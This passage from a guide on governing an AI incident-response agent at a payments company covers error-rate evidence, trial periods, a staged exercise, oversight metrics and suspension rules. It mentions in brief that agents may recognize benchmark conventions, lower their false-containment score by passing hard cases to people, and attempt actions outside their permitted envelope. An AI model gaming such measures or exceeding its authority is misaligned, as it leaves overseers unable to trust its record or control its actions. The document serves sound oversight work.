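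On the earlier figures, letting the agent disconnect the gateway alone is the better choice only if no more than about 6 per cent of its disconnections would be false alarms. Supporting the claim that it meets this limit would take 47 correct disconnections in a row, or 47 years at one a year. If a mistaken shutdown costs $7.2 million because restarting takes two days, the agent would need 541 in a row. A good record on laptops can't substitute for this record, because the gateway decision depends on different evidence and can go wrong in different ways.

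*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, sets much shorter trials. An agent may act alone and notify people afterwards if it has spent four weeks making recommendations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. After another eight weeks with over 99 per cent accuracy and no critical incidents, it can qualify for full autonomy within its domain. The technical and business owners must sign every promotion, and the security team must also sign the one that lets the agent act alone. A risk committee must approve promotion to the highest level.

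Four weeks would give the payments company about 30 laptops to score the agent on, and even if the agent got them all right, its error rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. The framework also measures accuracy partly by how often people accept the agent's recommendations, so an officer who approves everything would give any agent a perfect score on that part.

The 3/*n* limit depends on several conditions that a company can easily overlook:

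- **Independence.** If the 300 laptops came from 30 faulty or genuine detections that each flagged ten machines, the evidence is closer to 30 decisions than to 300.
- **Representative cases.** If only 12 of the 300 were administrators' laptops at night, the limit for that group is 22 per cent.
- **Finding the errors.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a count of zero. If the company's reviewers notice only half of the agent's errors, 300 apparently clean decisions support a limit of 2 per cent.

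One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. That hardly matters for laptops, but the company has to report the new figure rather than explain the error away and restart the count.

### Simulated incidents and attackers who adapt

A simulator could give the agent 47 gateway incidents in an afternoon. If the agent wrongly disconnects the gateway in one of them, engineers have found a fault to fix. But 47 correct decisions don't establish its error rate in real incidents, because the simulator's builders chose the mix of cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that planted faults differ from gradual or overlapping ones, and that agents may recognize the conventions of a benchmark. If engineers made the 47 incidents by changing only the names and times in five scripts, the company learns little more than it would from five.

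Simulations are better for testing the equipment around the agent. Engineers can check whether the enforcing program blocks a forbidden action, how long a halt takes, and whether the hold on route changes stays in place when a server fails. They can also test situations that have never occurred at the company.

The inference is weaker still for intrusions than for faults such as full disks, because the 3/*n* limit assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and intruders may change their behaviour to avoid detection. If the agent misses 1 per cent of intrusions, an attacker who tries 100 variations has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, assuming the attempts are independent, and can then reuse it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) names the lack of formal safety guarantees under manipulation or changed conditions as the main limitation of autonomous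 incident response.

The company should therefore pay testers to search for failures and record how many attempts each took. Ghanem advises keeping test cases secret and rotating them, because an attacker who learns them can prepare for them. The caps already in the entries are also more reliable here than a measured error rate, because they don't depend on how the attacker behaves.

### An exercise in which three things go wrong

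The company can test the whole arrangement at night with a copy of the gateway, a spare laptop and the officers' real telephones. A facilitator prepares the failures and knows the true explanation. Staff know that exercises happen but not when. If a real incident begins, the facilitator uses an agreed phrase to end the exercise.

| Time | What the facilitator has arranged | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
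| 02:10 | A contractor starts an approved repair, using an administrator's login on a new laptop; the calendar has the wrong date | The agent isolates the laptop and holds route changes |
| 02:15 | The repair changes six routes despite the hold, and the agent reports an intruder | A program rings the officer and both deputies, whose phones are off |
| 02:30 | Nobody has answered | The program withholds the settlement file and keeps ringing; the gateway stays connected |
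| 02:35 | The gateway's own log contains the repair's ticket number | The engineer on duty finds it, rejects the agent's report and stops the agent from acting |
| 02:40 | The command that releases the hold fails | The engineer starts the written manual procedure and rings the head of payments |
| 03:25 | The head of payments can check the six changes | She confirms them and releases the file before 04:00 |

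If the agent works out that the changes came from a repair, the facilitator gives the engineer a prepared false report instead, so that the exercise still tests the people. Someone should time these intervals:

- from the alert to the isolation and to the hold
- from the first telephone call to a qualified answer, or to the default
- from the false report to the engineer's rejection of it
- from her order to stop the agent to a check, made outside the agent, that it has lost its access
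- from the start of the rollback to a verified safe state

Kang and colleagues call the last of these "recovery completion time". Before the facilitator explains the scenario, participants should also write down what they believed at each point and why. The record should include any wrong telephone numbers, any improvised steps, and whether the log captured the failed command.

If a rollback rehearsal fails or exceeds its time limit, Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's authority until a repeat test succeeds. The facilitator caused the failure at 02:40, so the fair test is whether the manual procedure works within, say, 45 minutes. If it doesn't, the agent's authority to hold route changes on the live gateway should end that night. Running all three failures together shows whether staff can cope but not which failure delayed them most, so the company should also run them separately.

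### Measures to follow

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False containment | Containments of harmless targets, divided by all the agent's containments | It falls if the agent leaves hard cases to people |
| Missed containment | Real intrusions that the agent ignored, divided by all those it had authority to contain | Staff can count only the intrusions that someone found |
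| Approval delay | Minutes from request to qualified answer, including the slowest 5% | An average hides the nights when nobody answered |
| Overrides | Refusals and reversals, divided by requests and actions | Zero may mean a perfect agent or an inattentive officer |
| Rollback success | Verified recoveries within the time limit, divided by attempts | A spare laptop is easier to restore than one in use |
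| Actions outside the envelope | Completed actions and blocked attempts, counted separately | Zero completed actions may hide many blocked attempts |

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how many cases the agent was eligible to handle as well as how many it attempted. An agent that acts on 10 easy alerts and passes 90 to analysts might have no false containments, but it has saved them little work.

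Missed containment is the hardest to measure because nobody re-examines most closed alerts. Suppose the agent closes 2,000 alerts a month and an analyst re-examines 100 chosen at random. If all 100 were harmless, the other 1,900 could still include nearly 60 real attacks. The company can reduce that uncertainty by sampling more alerts from administrators' accounts and the gateway, where a missed attack would do the most harm.

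Overrides and delays can also show whether approval is still worth requiring. Ghanem hypothesizes that when there are many requests, auditing a sample of the actions agents take on their own will catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action. The company could test this on laptops by planting the same errors in both arrangements.

### Expiry and suspension

Every authority entry needs a list of events that require a new decision, and an expiry date in case nobody notices one of those events. When an entry expires, the agent should go back to asking for approval until the accountable person renews the entry based on the agent's recent record. The gateway entry lasts three months, in which the agent might place two holds. Two correct holds are almost no evidence that the agent is reliable, so whoever renews the entry should rely on the exercises and the modest harm a wrong hold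 would do, and record this as the reason.

Some events should suspend authority immediately.

| Event | What the agent loses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | All independent action | Replay and shadow mode with the new model |
| A rollback test fails or overruns | The action that the test covers | A repeat test that succeeds |
| A named officer leaves or changes jobs | Independent action under entries that name her | Her successor signs those entries and completes a test call |
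| The agent completes an action outside its envelope | All power to act | An explanation from independent records, a repair and a new signature |
| A log source stops or changes | Any action whose conditions depend on it | An engineer restores it and replays recent alerts |

A model change matters because the old model made the 300 correct decisions. Ghanem also wants the company to remeasure how often the agent and its checker make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues add that an agent's tools can change while the model's name stays the same, so the entry should list the versions of both the model and the tools. Engineers can avoid a gap by running the new model in shadow mode beside the old one before switching. If the supplier withdraws the old model early, the company can fall back on the ordinary program, as it would after a halt.

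The company should not suspend an agent for every mistake. Wrongly isolating two laptops costs $1,000, while making the agent wait 20 minutes for approval during one real intrusion could cost $40,000. The company should investigate the two isolations and leave the agent's authority in place, unless they suggest a faulty detection that will flag many more machines.

A suspension takes effect only when a person or program removes the permission. An ordinary program can check every hour whether the model version, staff list and test results still match each entry, and withdraw the agent's access if they don't. Only the people who signed the entry, or their successors, should be able to restore access. Before signing again, they should check that the agent's actual permissions still match the written ones.
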